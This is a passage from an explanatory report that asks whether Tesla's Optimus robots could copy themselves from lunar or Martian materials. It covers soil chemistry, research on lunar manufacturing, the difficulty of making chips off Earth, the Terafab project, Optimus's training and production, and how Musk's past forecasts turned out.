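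Carbon is a difficult element too, like copper and neodymium. The soil contains only 104 parts per million of it, so if carbon in plastics made up a tenth of the robot, R would go back up to about 1,000. The designers would have to replace the plastic casing with metal, and the insulation and seals with something like glass fibre or silicone.

Importing the difficult parts would be far easier. Bringing four kilograms of copper and neodymium from Earth for each robot would reduce the soil the factory needs by 270 tons per robot. SpaceX's filings describe much the same approach for its lunar factories, but Musk's August definition rules it out.

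### What is known about Optimus

Tesla has not published a breakdown of Optimus by material, so nobody outside the company can calculate its actual extraction ratio (R), but some of the difficult ingredients are public. The 2022 prototype had 28 actuators (motor units that move its joints), not counting those in the hands, and a 2.3 kilowatt-hour lithium-ion battery. A battery of that size contains roughly a quarter of a kilogram of lithium. Lunar soil has 12.9 parts per million of lithium, so the battery alone implies an R of about 260.

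The motors contain rare-earth magnets. Musk told investors in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on these magnets were affecting Optimus production, and that Tesla was seeking a licence to buy them. Press reports and analysts have also named Chinese companies, including Sanhua and Tuopu, as suppliers or likely suppliers of actuators, but Tesla hasn't released a full list of suppliers. If Tesla struggled to do without one country's magnets when it could choose among thousands of suppliers on Earth, it is a long way from building Optimus without any of them.

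Precision is another problem, and R doesn't measure it. Some of the prototype's joints used roller screws, in which small threaded rollers turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Manufacturers grind these screws from hardened steel to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. The 1980 study estimated that its plaster castings would be accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre before laser finishing. A lunar factory would need either much better machine tools, which it would also have to copy, or a robot with cruder joints.

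Tesla designed Optimus for mass production on Earth, where copper and magnets are easy to buy. If a humanoid robot is ever made from lunar soil, it will probably be a different machine that shares the name and some of the software. That wouldn't falsify Musk's claim, since products change, but Tesla's progress in making the present robot cheaply is weak evidence of whether anyone can make the lunar one.

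### How Mars differs

Several of these shortages are much less serious on Mars. The Martian atmosphere is about 95% carbon dioxide, which supplies carbon for plastics. The planet also has large amounts of water ice, which supplies hydrogen, so the hydrogen supply that worried the 1980 team would not be a problem there. The MOXIE instrument on the Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. Martian soil also contains more sulphur and chlorine than lunar soil, and both are useful for making acids.

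Metals could also be easier to find on Mars than on the Moon. Hot water and volcanic activity concentrated much of Earth's copper into ore, and Mars once had both. The Moon had volcanoes but almost no water. Mars may therefore have copper deposits far richer than its average soil, but nobody has yet mapped one worth mining.

Power is harder to supply on Mars because sunlight there is about 43% as strong as near Earth. Solar panels rated at a gigawatt near Earth would produce about 430 megawatts at noon under a clear sky, and dust storms can cut that sharply for weeks. Mars's thin air would also interfere with processes that use the Moon's natural vacuum, such as condensing aluminium vapour into sheet, so a Martian factory would need vacuum chambers and pumps.

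On chemistry alone, Mars looks like the better place for a self-copying industry. But as NASA stressed, whether a factory can make all its parts from local soil depends on both the machine and the soil, so one that can do it on the Moon might not be able to on Mars. To build on "any sufficiently large planet or moon", Musk's system would have to redesign itself for each place or carry the equipment for all of them.

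### A shorter parts list

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has spent about a decade trying to design machines that could be made from lunar materials. His 2016 paper *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* argues that the only way to reach closure is to use fewer materials, fewer kinds of part and fewer manufacturing processes. Each kind of part needs its own set of processes, so eliminating one can also eliminate the machines that perform them. This shortens the starting list in NASA's condition and lowers r.

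Ellery's plan centers on the electric motor. Lathes, drills, pumps, rovers and 3D printers are mostly motors in different arrangements, so a factory that could make motors, along with their sensors and controls, could make most of its other machines. Ellery would avoid permanent magnets by putting coils in both the moving and the fixed halves of the motor, as in a vacuum cleaner. Ellery considers strong magnets unrealistic on the Moon, even though some lunar soils have much more neodymium than average, about 460 parts per million by Ellery's figures. The formula gives an R of only about 12 for neodymium in such soil, so the amount may not be the main obstacle. The rare earths behave so much alike that refiners need long chains of chemical steps to separate them, and a self-copying factory would have to copy that refinery too.

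*Lunar Demandite* (Ellery, 2022) concludes that the Moon could, with provisos, supply everything in a typical spacecraft. "Demandite" means the mix of materials that a product requires. Aluminium would make up 40 to 50% of the dry mass and serve as structure, wiring and heat radiators. Wrought iron would do for much of the rest, since it doesn't rust without air. Glass fibre would insulate the wires, silicon steel would form the motor cores, and vacuum tubes would replace chips. Ellery also suggests calcium for wiring. Weight for weight, it conducts better than copper, and although it corrodes quickly in air, it would last in a vacuum.

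The nickel, cobalt and tungsten would come from metal asteroids that struck the Moon, so the factory would need a crater where enough of the asteroid survived. *Lunar Demandite* expects to find nickel-iron in some craters, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states that adding asteroid material allows full physical closure. Finding such a crater is a reasonable hope, but the factory can't be built just anywhere on the Moon.

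Another exception is the chemicals that the factory uses to process soil. *Ceramics* (2025), a review of ceramics for lunar industry, allows these to be imported from Earth as long as the factory recycles them. Recycling could sustain a single factory for a long time, but each copy of the factory would need its own tank of acid in addition to the one being recycled. Either imports grow with the number of factories, or the chlorine for the acid has to be extracted from soil that contains about 26 parts per million of it.

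According to the same review, plastics are an unsolved problem. Most methods of 3D-printing ceramics use a plastic binder, and the Moon has very little carbon to make one. The review concludes that lunar industry will fail unless someone finds a substitute or a better source of carbon. This fits the estimate above, in which plastics alone brought a robot's R to about 1,000.

Progress on the motor has been slow. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025) describes printing the parts of a direct-current motor and assembling them by hand. The rotor was plastic filled with iron particles, the magnets were made by a printer that glues powder together, and the coils were layers of copper. The motor ran poorly because the team could not pack the copper windings tightly enough, and aluminium windings would have to be bulkier still. The experiment shows that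 a printer can produce each part of a working motor, which RepRap did not manage. But the motor relied on plastic, permanent magnets and copper, which are among the hardest things to get from lunar soil.

### What people have made from simulated soil

Real lunar soil is too scarce to use by the kilogram, so researchers mostly work with simulants, mixtures of crushed Earth rock that imitate it. They have had some success with individual materials.

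Aluminium is the most useful of these for Ellery's plan. Ellery (2025), in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, reports turning simulated highland soil into aluminium wire for a 3D printer. Magnets first concentrate anorthite, a mineral made of calcium, aluminium, silicon and oxygen. Two rounds of hydrochloric acid break it down into alumina, silica and calcium chloride. An electric current then splits the alumina into aluminium and oxygen in a bath of that calcium chloride, kept molten at about 900°C. The process wastes almost nothing. According to *Ceramics*, the metal was 95% pure, which could be enough for brackets and frames. Electrical wire would need another refining step, because impurities raise its resistance and manufacturers on Earth normally make it from aluminium that is at least 99.5% pure.

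Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, uses no acid. Its system, Blue Alchemist, melts the soil and passes a current through it, which frees oxygen and leaves iron, silicon and aluminium behind. This method, molten regolith electrolysis, runs at around 1,650°C, much hotter than the salt bath, but needs no imported chemicals. In an announcement reprinted by collectSPACE, Blue Origin (2023) said it could turn simulated soil into solar cells and aluminium wire, and that its silicon was more than 99.999% pure. The company also makes cover glass from the leftovers, since an unprotected cell would last only days on the Moon. Universe Today's *Blue Origin is Building Solar Cells out of (Simulated) Lunar Regolith* describes the cells as working and made only from simulant.

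If that holds up at scale, it would be the best news so far for Musk's idea, because the power supply could be expanded using local soil. Blue Origin has yet to show the process running autonomously. Its 2023 agreement with NASA called for an autonomous demonstration in simulated lunar conditions by 2026. In September 2025, the design passed its final review before that demonstration, according to SatNews (2025). The company was still preparing for the demonstration in early 2026, according to *From moon dust to moon colonies* (Marks, 2026).

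People's Daily Online's *Lunar-soil fibers could be used for future Moon bases* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers made fibres from lunar soil and sent samples to the Chinese space station to see how they withstand exposure to space. The 1980 factory would have used spun basalt for much the same purposes, including insulation for its wires.

All this work is still on a small scale. In late 2024, Kennedy Space Center and the Houston company Lunar Resources kept 25 kilograms of simulant molten in a vacuum for nine hours and drew off oxygen at an average of 0.07 kilograms an hour, according to *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production*. Tomaswick (2026), in *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing*, calls it the first successful mass production of oxygen by this method. The run yielded about 0.6 kilograms, perhaps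 6% of the oxygen in the batch. The 1980 factory, with its single 100-ton seed, would have needed 25 kilograms of soil every three and a quarter minutes, all year round.

Scale will probably improve with money and time, since bigger reactors are physically possible. Joining the steps may be harder. These groups have made oxygen, wire, glass and solar cells with furnaces, electrodes, pumps and instruments bought on Earth. None has reported making a working part for its equipment from the metal that equipment produced.

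## Making the computer chips away from Earth

Silicon makes up about a fifth of lunar soil by weight, so a factory on the Moon would have plenty of the main ingredient of computer chips. The hard part is purifying it and then forming billions of tiny switches, called transistors, on its surface. Blue Origin has made silicon from simulated lunar soil that is more than 99.999% pure, which may be good enough for solar cells. Chipmakers generally want at least 99.9999999%, which allows about one foreign atom in a billion instead of one in a hundred thousand.

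### Why chips are so difficult

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it through a stencil called a photomask, and wash away the parts the light changed. They then etch the bare areas or deposit another material there. An advanced chip takes around a thousand steps over about three months.

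Each step in making a chip has to work almost every time. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each works 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips survive. If each works 99.99% of the time, 90% do. Industry watchers think more than 60% of the chips made with Samsung's newest process are now good, according to IT之家's *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (2026), a Chinese news report. For a 60% yield over 1,000 equally reliable steps, each step would have to work about 99.95% of the time.

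The size of the transistors depends mostly on the projection step, lithography. A standard formula gives the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k, usually around 0.3, depends on the chipmaker's process. According to *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024), the best older machines use ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and print features a little over 30 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print features 13 nanometres wide. The newest EUV machines, called High-NA, take in a wider cone of light and can print features 8 nanometres wide.

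Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so these machines work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. The Moon would provide the vacuum, but it also has plenty of fine, clinging dust, and a single speck can ruin a chip.

### NASA's chip plant and a modern one

The 1980 team wanted its lunar factory to make its own chips. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team estimated that the chip plant would have a mass of 7 tons and use about 20 kilowatts of power. The team's list of required elements included those needed for chipmaking chemicals.

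A single High-NA machine weighs 150 tons, 1.5 times as much as NASA's entire seed. It travels in 250 crates, and 250 engineers need six months to assemble it, according to Intel figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It will draw about 1,400 kilowatts, 70 times as much as NASA's chip plant, and ordinary EUV machines draw up to 1,170, according to Maruccia's *EUV chip production will soon reach record levels of energy consumption*. *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation*, from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of these machines, gives 5.5 kilowatt-hours for each pass of a wafer through one of its ordinary EUV models. At 220 wafers an hour, that comes to 1,210 kilowatts, close to Maruccia's figure for ordinary machines.

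Lithography accounts for only about a tenth of a modern chip plant's electricity. Maruccia cites a forecast that 59 plants with EUV machines will use 54,000 gigawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of about 104 megawatts each. Fortune (2024) gives 100 megawatts for a large plant.

Chip plants also need very pure water to rinse the wafers. The first Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses about 4.75 million gallons a day, of which 65% is recycled, according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025). That leaves about 6,300 tons of fresh water a day. The hydrogen that NASA's factory was meant to extract in a year would make less than two tons of water. A lunar plant could use radiators where TSMC uses cooling towers, and it could mine polar ice, but it would still have to recycle nearly all of its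 water. TSMC has told the US government that it will install a system to reuse at least 95% of its water, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024).

A lunar base wouldn't need such a large plant, though. Suppose each robot contains 20 square centimetres of silicon, counting its processors, its memory and the small chips that run its motors. At a 60% yield, a million robots would take about 50,000 wafers. If every wafer went through an EUV machine 20 times, one machine could handle them all in around six months. If the rest of the plant shrank in proportion, the whole plant would draw about 11 megawatts, or 1% of the gigawatt in Musk's August post, so electricity is probably not the main obstacle.

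The supply chain is a much bigger problem, because even a small chip plant needs complete EUV machines. ASML, which makes them, has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and EUV machines are only one of the many kinds of machine in a chip plant. TSMC's Arizona site also buys equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, among others, and very pure hydrogen, helium, nitrogen and argon from two gas companies, according to Wikipedia's *TSMC Arizona*. To meet NASA's condition for closure, a self-copying industry would have to make all of these machines, their parts and the gases itself, so chips probably add more new kinds of part than anything else in the robot.

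### Who makes the chips for Optimus

Tesla designs its own processors, and other companies make them. Its current chip, AI4, runs its cars. The next one, AI5, should have about ten times AI4's raw computing power and will go first into Optimus and Tesla's AI training clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026).

Samsung will make AI5 in Taylor, Texas, and TSMC will make it in Arizona. 황 (2026), in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*, a Korean report on Tesla's July earnings call, adds that Musk also thanked Micron, which makes memory chips. That month a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that the design of Samsung's version was finished and that the company would use its 2-nanometre process, then deleted the post, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*. ("2-nanometre" is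 the name of a generation of technology. The printed features are larger.)

On 3 December 2026 Musk said he expected volume production of the AI5 chip around the second quarter of 2027. He also argued that today's suppliers cannot make enough chips for Optimus production to grow as he wants, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. His answer is Terafab, a chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas.

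### Terafab

Musk launched Terafab in March 2026 to make more than a terawatt of chips a year, measured by the power they draw. He said that Optimus alone would need 100 to 200 gigawatts of chips and that satellites would need terawatts, according to Tesla North's *Tesla and SpaceX Unveil ‘Terafab’ to Build a Galactic AI Infrastructure* (2026). Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?* puts current production at 20 gigawatts a year, or 2% of a terawatt.

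The main site, in Grimes County, would cover 100 million square feet, more than five times the floor space of the world's largest building. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reported that the first phase would cost at least $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs. SpaceX's *Project Description*, in an application for state tax relief, puts the cost of up to four phases at $55 billion to $119 billion. Electrek's sceptical account of the March launch, *Tesla and SpaceX announce $25B 'Terafab' chip factory*, said it would be the largest chip plant ever built "by an absurd margin".

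Terafab has not made any chips yet. Tesla began building a smaller research plant beside its Austin car factory in April 2026 and expects to start installing equipment in the first half of 2027. If all goes well, Terafab will produce its first test chips in June 2027 and reach volume production at the end of 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese summary of the December shareholder meeting. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run an advanced chip plant before, so these dates could easily slip.

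Terafab would put chip design, photomasks, processors, memory and packaging on one campus. That is closer to what a self-copying industry needs than today's arrangement, in which different companies do these jobs on different continents. But according to the application to Texas, the advanced processes will come through partnerships with "established semiconductor manufacturing and equipment providers". Terafab would use lithography machines but not make them. The Moon also lacks the natural gas that Terafab would depend on for power, according to TechSpot, and has no reservoir like the nearby one it would depend on for water, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*.

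Tesla and SpaceX have announced no plan to make chips on the Moon. Terafab's website describes "a chip factory built for Earth and orbit" and lists lunar mass drivers as the next step, but a mass driver only launches satellites. The petawatt a year that Musk hopes to launch with one would require the planned output of a thousand Terafabs. If those plants were all on Earth, rockets would have to carry the chips to the Moon before the mass driver could launch them.

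### Bringing the chips by rocket

The simplest solution is to import the chips, as SpaceX's filings propose for its lunar factories. Tesla hasn't said how much the chips in an Optimus weigh, so the masses below are assumptions based on the same 20 square centimetres of silicon per robot.

| Cargo | Per robot | Per million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Bare silicon | 4 g | 4 tons |
| Chips in protective packages | 100 g | 100 tons |
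| Complete computers, with boards and cooling | 2 kg | 2,000 tons |

Packaged chips would be about 0.14% of the mass of a 73-kilogram robot. A population that started at a million would pass 500 million after nine doublings, and the next doubling would take only about 51,000 tons of chips. Terafab's website gives a goal of launching 10 million tons a year. If SpaceX got anywhere near that, the weight of the chips would hardly matter.

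Importing chips wouldn't make the robots less intelligent, and new robots would get better chips as designers on Earth improved them. But a base that makes 99.9% of each robot and no chips would still depend on Earth. If deliveries stopped, it couldn't add any working robots, and its existing ones would gradually fail. If their chips lasted ten years on average, a million robots would need about 10 tons of replacement chips a year to keep their numbers steady.

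A stockpile of 1,500 tons of packaged chips, for example, would supply 15 million robots, enough for a population of one million to double four times. After that, the population could not grow without more chips. The base could reduce its imports by making simple chips for motors and sensors and buying only processors and memory. The planetary scientist Philip Metzger has proposed a schedule for phasing out imported electronics.

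### Making older chips

A lunar factory could also make chips with larger features. The processor in Tesla's 2019 self-driving computer has about six billion transistors, and Samsung made it on a 14-nanometre process without EUV machines. Returning to that generation would remove the most difficult machine in the plant, but the factory would still need extremely pure silicon, vacuum chambers, photomasks and hundreds of other steps. It also wouldn't save much power, since EUV uses only about a tenth of a modern plant's electricity.

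Robots with such chips would probably be slower and less adaptable. IT之家 reports that Musk considers AI4 good enough to make Tesla's cars far safer than human drivers, yet he is giving the much faster AI5 to Optimus first. This suggests he expects the robot to need more computing power than a car, although the limited supply of AI5 may also be a reason. Better software could narrow the gap, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

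Much older chips would be easier to make but could not run a robot like Optimus. Intel's 8086 processor, from 1978, had about 29,000 transistors. An AI chip with 50 billion transistors has as many as 1.7 million 8086s, which would cover 57 square metres of silicon. NASA's estimate of a 7-ton plant is much more reasonable for making only chips like the 8086, which could still control pumps and furnaces. NASA's Perseverance rover drives around Mars with a main processor of only about 10 million transistors, but it moves slowly and people on Earth plan most of its work. Ellery's vacuum tubes would be an even bigger step back. ENIAC, a 1940s computer, used about 18,000 of them and weighed about 30 tons.

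### Sharing computers

A central computer could also do most of the robots' computing, leaving each robot with only simple chips for balance and reflexes. The 1980 design was similar, with a main computer that controlled smaller ones and was partly buried to protect it from radiation. A central computer can be heavy, so it could use older chips that would not fit in a robot's body. It could also serve more robots than it could run at once, provided enough of them were always idle or charging.

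The savings are limited if the robots work around the clock. Dividing Musk's 100 to 200 gigawatts of chips among the billion Optimus robots cited on Terafab's website gives 100 to 200 watts per robot, so a million robots would need 100 to 200 megawatts for computing, wherever the chips were. If locally made older chips used ten times as much energy for the same work, the central computer would need one to two gigawatts, more than the power supply in Musk's August post.

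Sharing a main computer also makes the robots depend on a radio link. The Moon's horizon is about 2.4 kilometres away for a robot of human height, so a large site would need relay towers. A fault in the main computer could also stop every robot at once.

The shared computers could also be on Earth, which would let lunar robots use the best chips available without shipping them to the Moon. Radio signals take about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, which is fast enough for planning a day's digging but too slow for catching a dropped tool. The robots would still need simple chips of their own, and they would lose most of their intelligence whenever the connection failed. For robots on Mars, the round trip takes between about 6 and 45 minutes, so the main computers would have to be on Mars.

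## What Optimus can do and how many exist

In Musk's August post, robots would do nearly all the work of building a civilization. They would have to dig, cast, wire, assemble and repair things, often in situations nobody had prepared them for. Optimus can't do this yet. Tesla now makes several hundred a week but uses most of them for testing and training.

### The current robot

Tesla is building the third version of Optimus, V3, and has published few figures for it. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, Musk described "a 70-kilogram robot" while explaining why it must not break down at work (Tesla, 2026). It has no wheels, so someone would have to carry a broken one out "like a body". Most other public figures come from earlier versions and may not apply to V3.

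| Feature | Latest public figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 70 kg | Musk, July 2026 |
| Actuators, not counting the hands | 28 | 2022 prototype |
| Each hand | 22 degrees of freedom | Hand that Tesla showed in November 2024 |
| Battery | 2.3 kilowatt-hours | 2022 prototype |
| Computer | AI5 chip from about April 2027 | Tesla's plan in October 2026 |

The 2022 prototype's hand had 11 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints could move, compared with about 27 in a human hand. Tesla said the prototype drew about 100 watts sitting still and 500 watts walking briskly, so its battery would have lasted 5 to 23 hours. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) gives the date for the AI5 chip. Until AI5 is available, the robot presumably runs on AI4, the chip in Tesla's cars.

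### Why the hand is hard to build

Musk says the hand is the main part of the design that Tesla still has to settle. According to KSL, he told investors that the hand must withstand a lot of wear, be "squishy enough to pick up delicate objects", and have sensors that repeated use doesn't damage. These requirements conflict, as they do in human skin, which can heal. Soft materials wear out faster than hard ones, and touch sensors work best near the surface, where the wear is worst.

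The robot's gears are also a problem. Lambert reports that on the October earnings call, a Tesla engineer said the custom gears still raised reliability concerns. At the December shareholder meeting, a questioner asked about the huge number of precision gears that a million robots would require. Musk said Tesla was developing new ways to make them, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

DoNews' *特斯拉Optimus V3量产遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news brief that calls for some caution because an AI system wrote it, adds that each hand contains more than 100 small parts, which people assemble. It also reports that the touch sensors proved unreliable, and that Tesla moved them into a glove-like cover that it can replace separately. That seems sensible, since the surface will wear out. Parolari's *Elon Musk quiere fabricar un millón de robots Optimus al año* (2026) reports that Tesla is still making robots with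 hands that are not the final design.

The hand matters more to the von Neumann claim than to Tesla's plans on Earth, because Optimus robots that build more Optimus robots would have to assemble the same hands they work with. At Tesla, people still do this assembly. Lunar dust would also wear the hands, because wind and water have never rounded its sharp grains, which scuffed the Apollo astronauts' gloves within days.

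The rest of the robot has to last too. Musk said in October that Tesla must make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. Tesla hasn't published the robot's actual lifetime. If robots lasted only a month, a population of a million would need 12 million replacements a year to stay the same size, which is more than Tesla hopes to make each year at its planned plant in Texas.

### How Tesla trains it

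Tesla controls Optimus with a neural network that turns camera images into movements, the same approach it uses for its self-driving software. The network learns tasks from examples instead of following steps written by engineers. So far, most of the examples come from people.

On the July call, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said Optimus can learn from watching workers in Tesla's factories and from internet videos of people doing things. He said a dedicated team also records a smaller number of high-quality demonstrations, which Tesla uses in the later stages of training. *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that trainers in Fremont wore helmets with cameras to record their work.

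The robots then practise in computer simulation and in the real world. Simulation is cheaper and safer because a simulated robot can fall over repeatedly without damage. But it reproduces friction, soft materials and tangled cables imperfectly, so skills that work in simulation can fail on a real robot.

For real-world practice, Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" of 10,000 to 20,000 robots. They would learn tasks by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. Musk compared them to toddlers, who start out wobbly and learn by playing. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the first robots from the new production line will go to the Academy. If Tesla makes 500 a week, it will take 20 to 40 weeks to fill it.

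Tesla needs the Academy because it has no fleet of working robots to learn from. About 1.7 million customers pay for its driving software, 凤凰网科技 reports. If each drives for an hour a day, they could supply 1.7 million hours of experience daily. An Academy of 20,000 robots practising 20 hours a day would produce 400,000 hours, roughly a quarter as much, and those hours would have to cover a far wider range of tasks than driving. The Academy would still provide much more practice than any robotics laboratory could.

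Tesla is also developing Digital Optimus, software that operates a computer by watching the screen. Musk said the physical robot will need this ability to know what to do when it encounters a touch screen. The ability would be useful in any factory, on Earth or elsewhere, because people control much industrial equipment through screens.

The training plan fits factory work on Earth better than work on the Moon. Tesla can record thousands of people assembling cars, but nobody has smelted aluminium on the Moon or repaired a furnace there. Robots could rehearse these jobs on Earth with copies of the lunar equipment, which would probably teach them most of what they need. In simulation or after landing, they would still have to learn how to walk and lift in a sixth of Earth's gravity and how dust behaves without air.

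### What Optimus has done by itself

Tesla has released many videos of Optimus, some of which depend more on a person's skill than on the robot's. In January 2024, Musk posted a video of the robot folding a shirt, then added that it could not yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles, with much help from remote operators. A remote operator also controlled the robot's new hand in a November video of it catching tennis balls.

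Other demonstrations appear to have been autonomous. A 2024 video showed Optimus, controlled by a neural network, sorting battery cells into trays. In May 2025 Tesla showed it putting rubbish in a bin, vacuuming and stirring a pot in response to instructions, and said that one network, trained partly on videos of people, had learned all these tasks. Tesla chose the tasks and rooms and which recordings to release, so the demonstrations don't show how often the robot fails or how it copes with an unfamiliar place.

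Musk set a stricter test on the July call, when he said a useful robot should be able to do a task without any programming, after someone asks it to or shows it a video. He said that no humanoid could do generalized tasks yet and that Optimus would be the first. In October he promised to release a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that Tesla had not programmed in advance.

There is little evidence that Optimus does useful factory work. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla was not using Optimus in its factories in any material way. The best later account is The Information's September report, *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, which Lambert (2026) summarizes in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Tesla has some robots working in its factories, but it keeps them in tightly controlled, supervised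 areas and programs them for specific tasks. It has not published how many parts they handle, how often they fail or how often people step in.

Figure, an American competitor, has published numbers of this kind. In November 2025 it reported that its Figure 02 robots had spent 11 months at BMW's factory in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. The robots did one narrow job, which was to pick up a part and place it in a welding fixture. Figure also reported that the forearm, which contains much of the machinery for the wrist and hand, failed more often than any other part, so Tesla's difficulties in this area aren't unique.

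Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, presented a production version of its Atlas robot in January 2026. Atlas can lift 50 kilograms and change its own batteries, a useful skill for a robot working without people. Hyundai plans to start using it in its Georgia factory in 2028. Lambert judges that Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla, though Musk has said that nobody is close. The Chinese company Unitree is developing an AI system that would let its humanoids improve without help from human engineers, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*. If it works, it could matter a great deal on another planet, where robots will constantly meet problems their designers didn't foresee.

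Musk said Optimus would be the "first" von Neumann machine, but it is far from obvious that Tesla is ahead of its competitors. Tesla's main advantages are probably its experience with mass production and close ties to SpaceX.

### How many Tesla has made

Tesla has not said how many Optimus robots exist. The Information reported that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, and that managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. If "several hundred" means 300 to 700, and production stayed at that level, Tesla made roughly 5,000 to 13,000 robots between the start of August and early December, or around 1% of the million in Musk's August post.

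Tesla builds the robots in Fremont, California, where it stopped making Model S and Model X cars in May to free up space. The new line should eventually make a million robots a year. By October Tesla had installed most of it and begun early production, but Musk said it would take at least another year to reach full speed, about 20,000 robots a week. TechRadar's headline that month, which had production ramping up "to hit 20,000 robots a week", gives this target, not the current rate. Meeting it would require finishing a robot every 30 seconds, day and night.

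Tesla has also started building a second plant in Austin, Texas, for a later version, Optimus 4. Musk hopes it will make ten million robots a year, though he called that aspirational. At the shareholder meeting, Tesla said the cost of making Optimus was approaching the expected cost of its Cybercab, a driverless taxi that sells for $29,990. If each robot costs somewhat less than that, Musk's first million might cost $20 billion to $30 billion, excluding launch costs.

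At that meeting, Tesla described the Fremont robots as its first of mass-production quality. The Information reported, however, that V3 is not the version Tesla plans to sell, and that the commercial version will have to pass stricter durability tests. Both accounts may be correct, since a factory can work well while the design it produces still needs changes.

### Who builds the robots

People still do much of the assembly. Lambert reports that Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and X lines to Optimus, and dozens more from the Model Y line. People put the hands together, and according to DoNews they have also had to repair some robots straight off the line because the equipment that positions parts was not accurate enough. Managers want a continuous automated line. Tesla has not announced that any Optimus helps build another, and accounts of the Fremont line describe people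 and ordinary automated machinery.

Optimus doesn't yet meet even the least demanding reading of Musk's claim, in which robots assemble more robots from delivered parts. That could change fairly soon. A robot that can move a part from a tray to a fixture could do some of the work on its own production line, and Figure announced in 2025 that it planned to use its humanoids to help build more of them. But assembling a complete robot without people is much harder than handing over parts.

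Musk said in December that Tesla itself makes almost all the equipment that manufactures Optimus, 凤凰网科技 reports. This is more encouraging for his idea, because a self-copying industry has to make its own production machines, and most companies buy theirs. Tesla presumably still buys many of the bearings, chips, motors and machine tools that go into this equipment, so it still depends on its suppliers.

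Tesla has also had to create much of the supply chain for Optimus. When it began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but almost every part of Optimus is new. Musk said in October that about 10,000 things have to go right, and that production will move "as fast as the slowest, least likely of the 10,000". Optimus 4 should use more parts made in-house, including circuit boards. If Tesla eventually makes most of the robot in one place, its engineers will know far more about what a lunar factory would need.

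### How Musk's earlier forecasts turned out

On 3 December, Musk forecast that Tesla would be building a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) notes that Musk gave no number of robots and had named the same period in October. Tesla also expects to deliver its first robots to outside companies around then, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or need doing around the clock.

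At the start of 2025, Musk predicted that Tesla would make thousands of Optimus robots that year (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Optimus robots will make up 80% of Tesla's value*). Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!* quotes him as saying that Tesla's internal plan was for roughly 10,000 but that it would probably build several thousand. Longport reports targets of 5,000 for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026. TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* reports that in January 2026 Tesla planned to start its first Optimus production line before the end of the year.

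| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026, "hopefully" | Tesla now expects its first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| 2025 | Thousands of robots in 2025 | Musk reportedly dropped the target of 5,000, mainly because of the hands |
| 2025 | 50,000 robots in 2026 | Perhaps 5,000 to 13,000 from August to early December |
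| January 2026 | First production line running by the end of 2026 | Early production had begun by October |

Tesla met both targets for starting something and missed those for large numbers or outside customers. Five forecasts are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that Tesla may well have a better robot by late 2027 and will probably have fewer of them than Musk's listeners expect. "At scale" is vague, since 50,000 robots a year would be an enormous number for a humanoid but only a twentieth of what the Fremont line is meant to produce.

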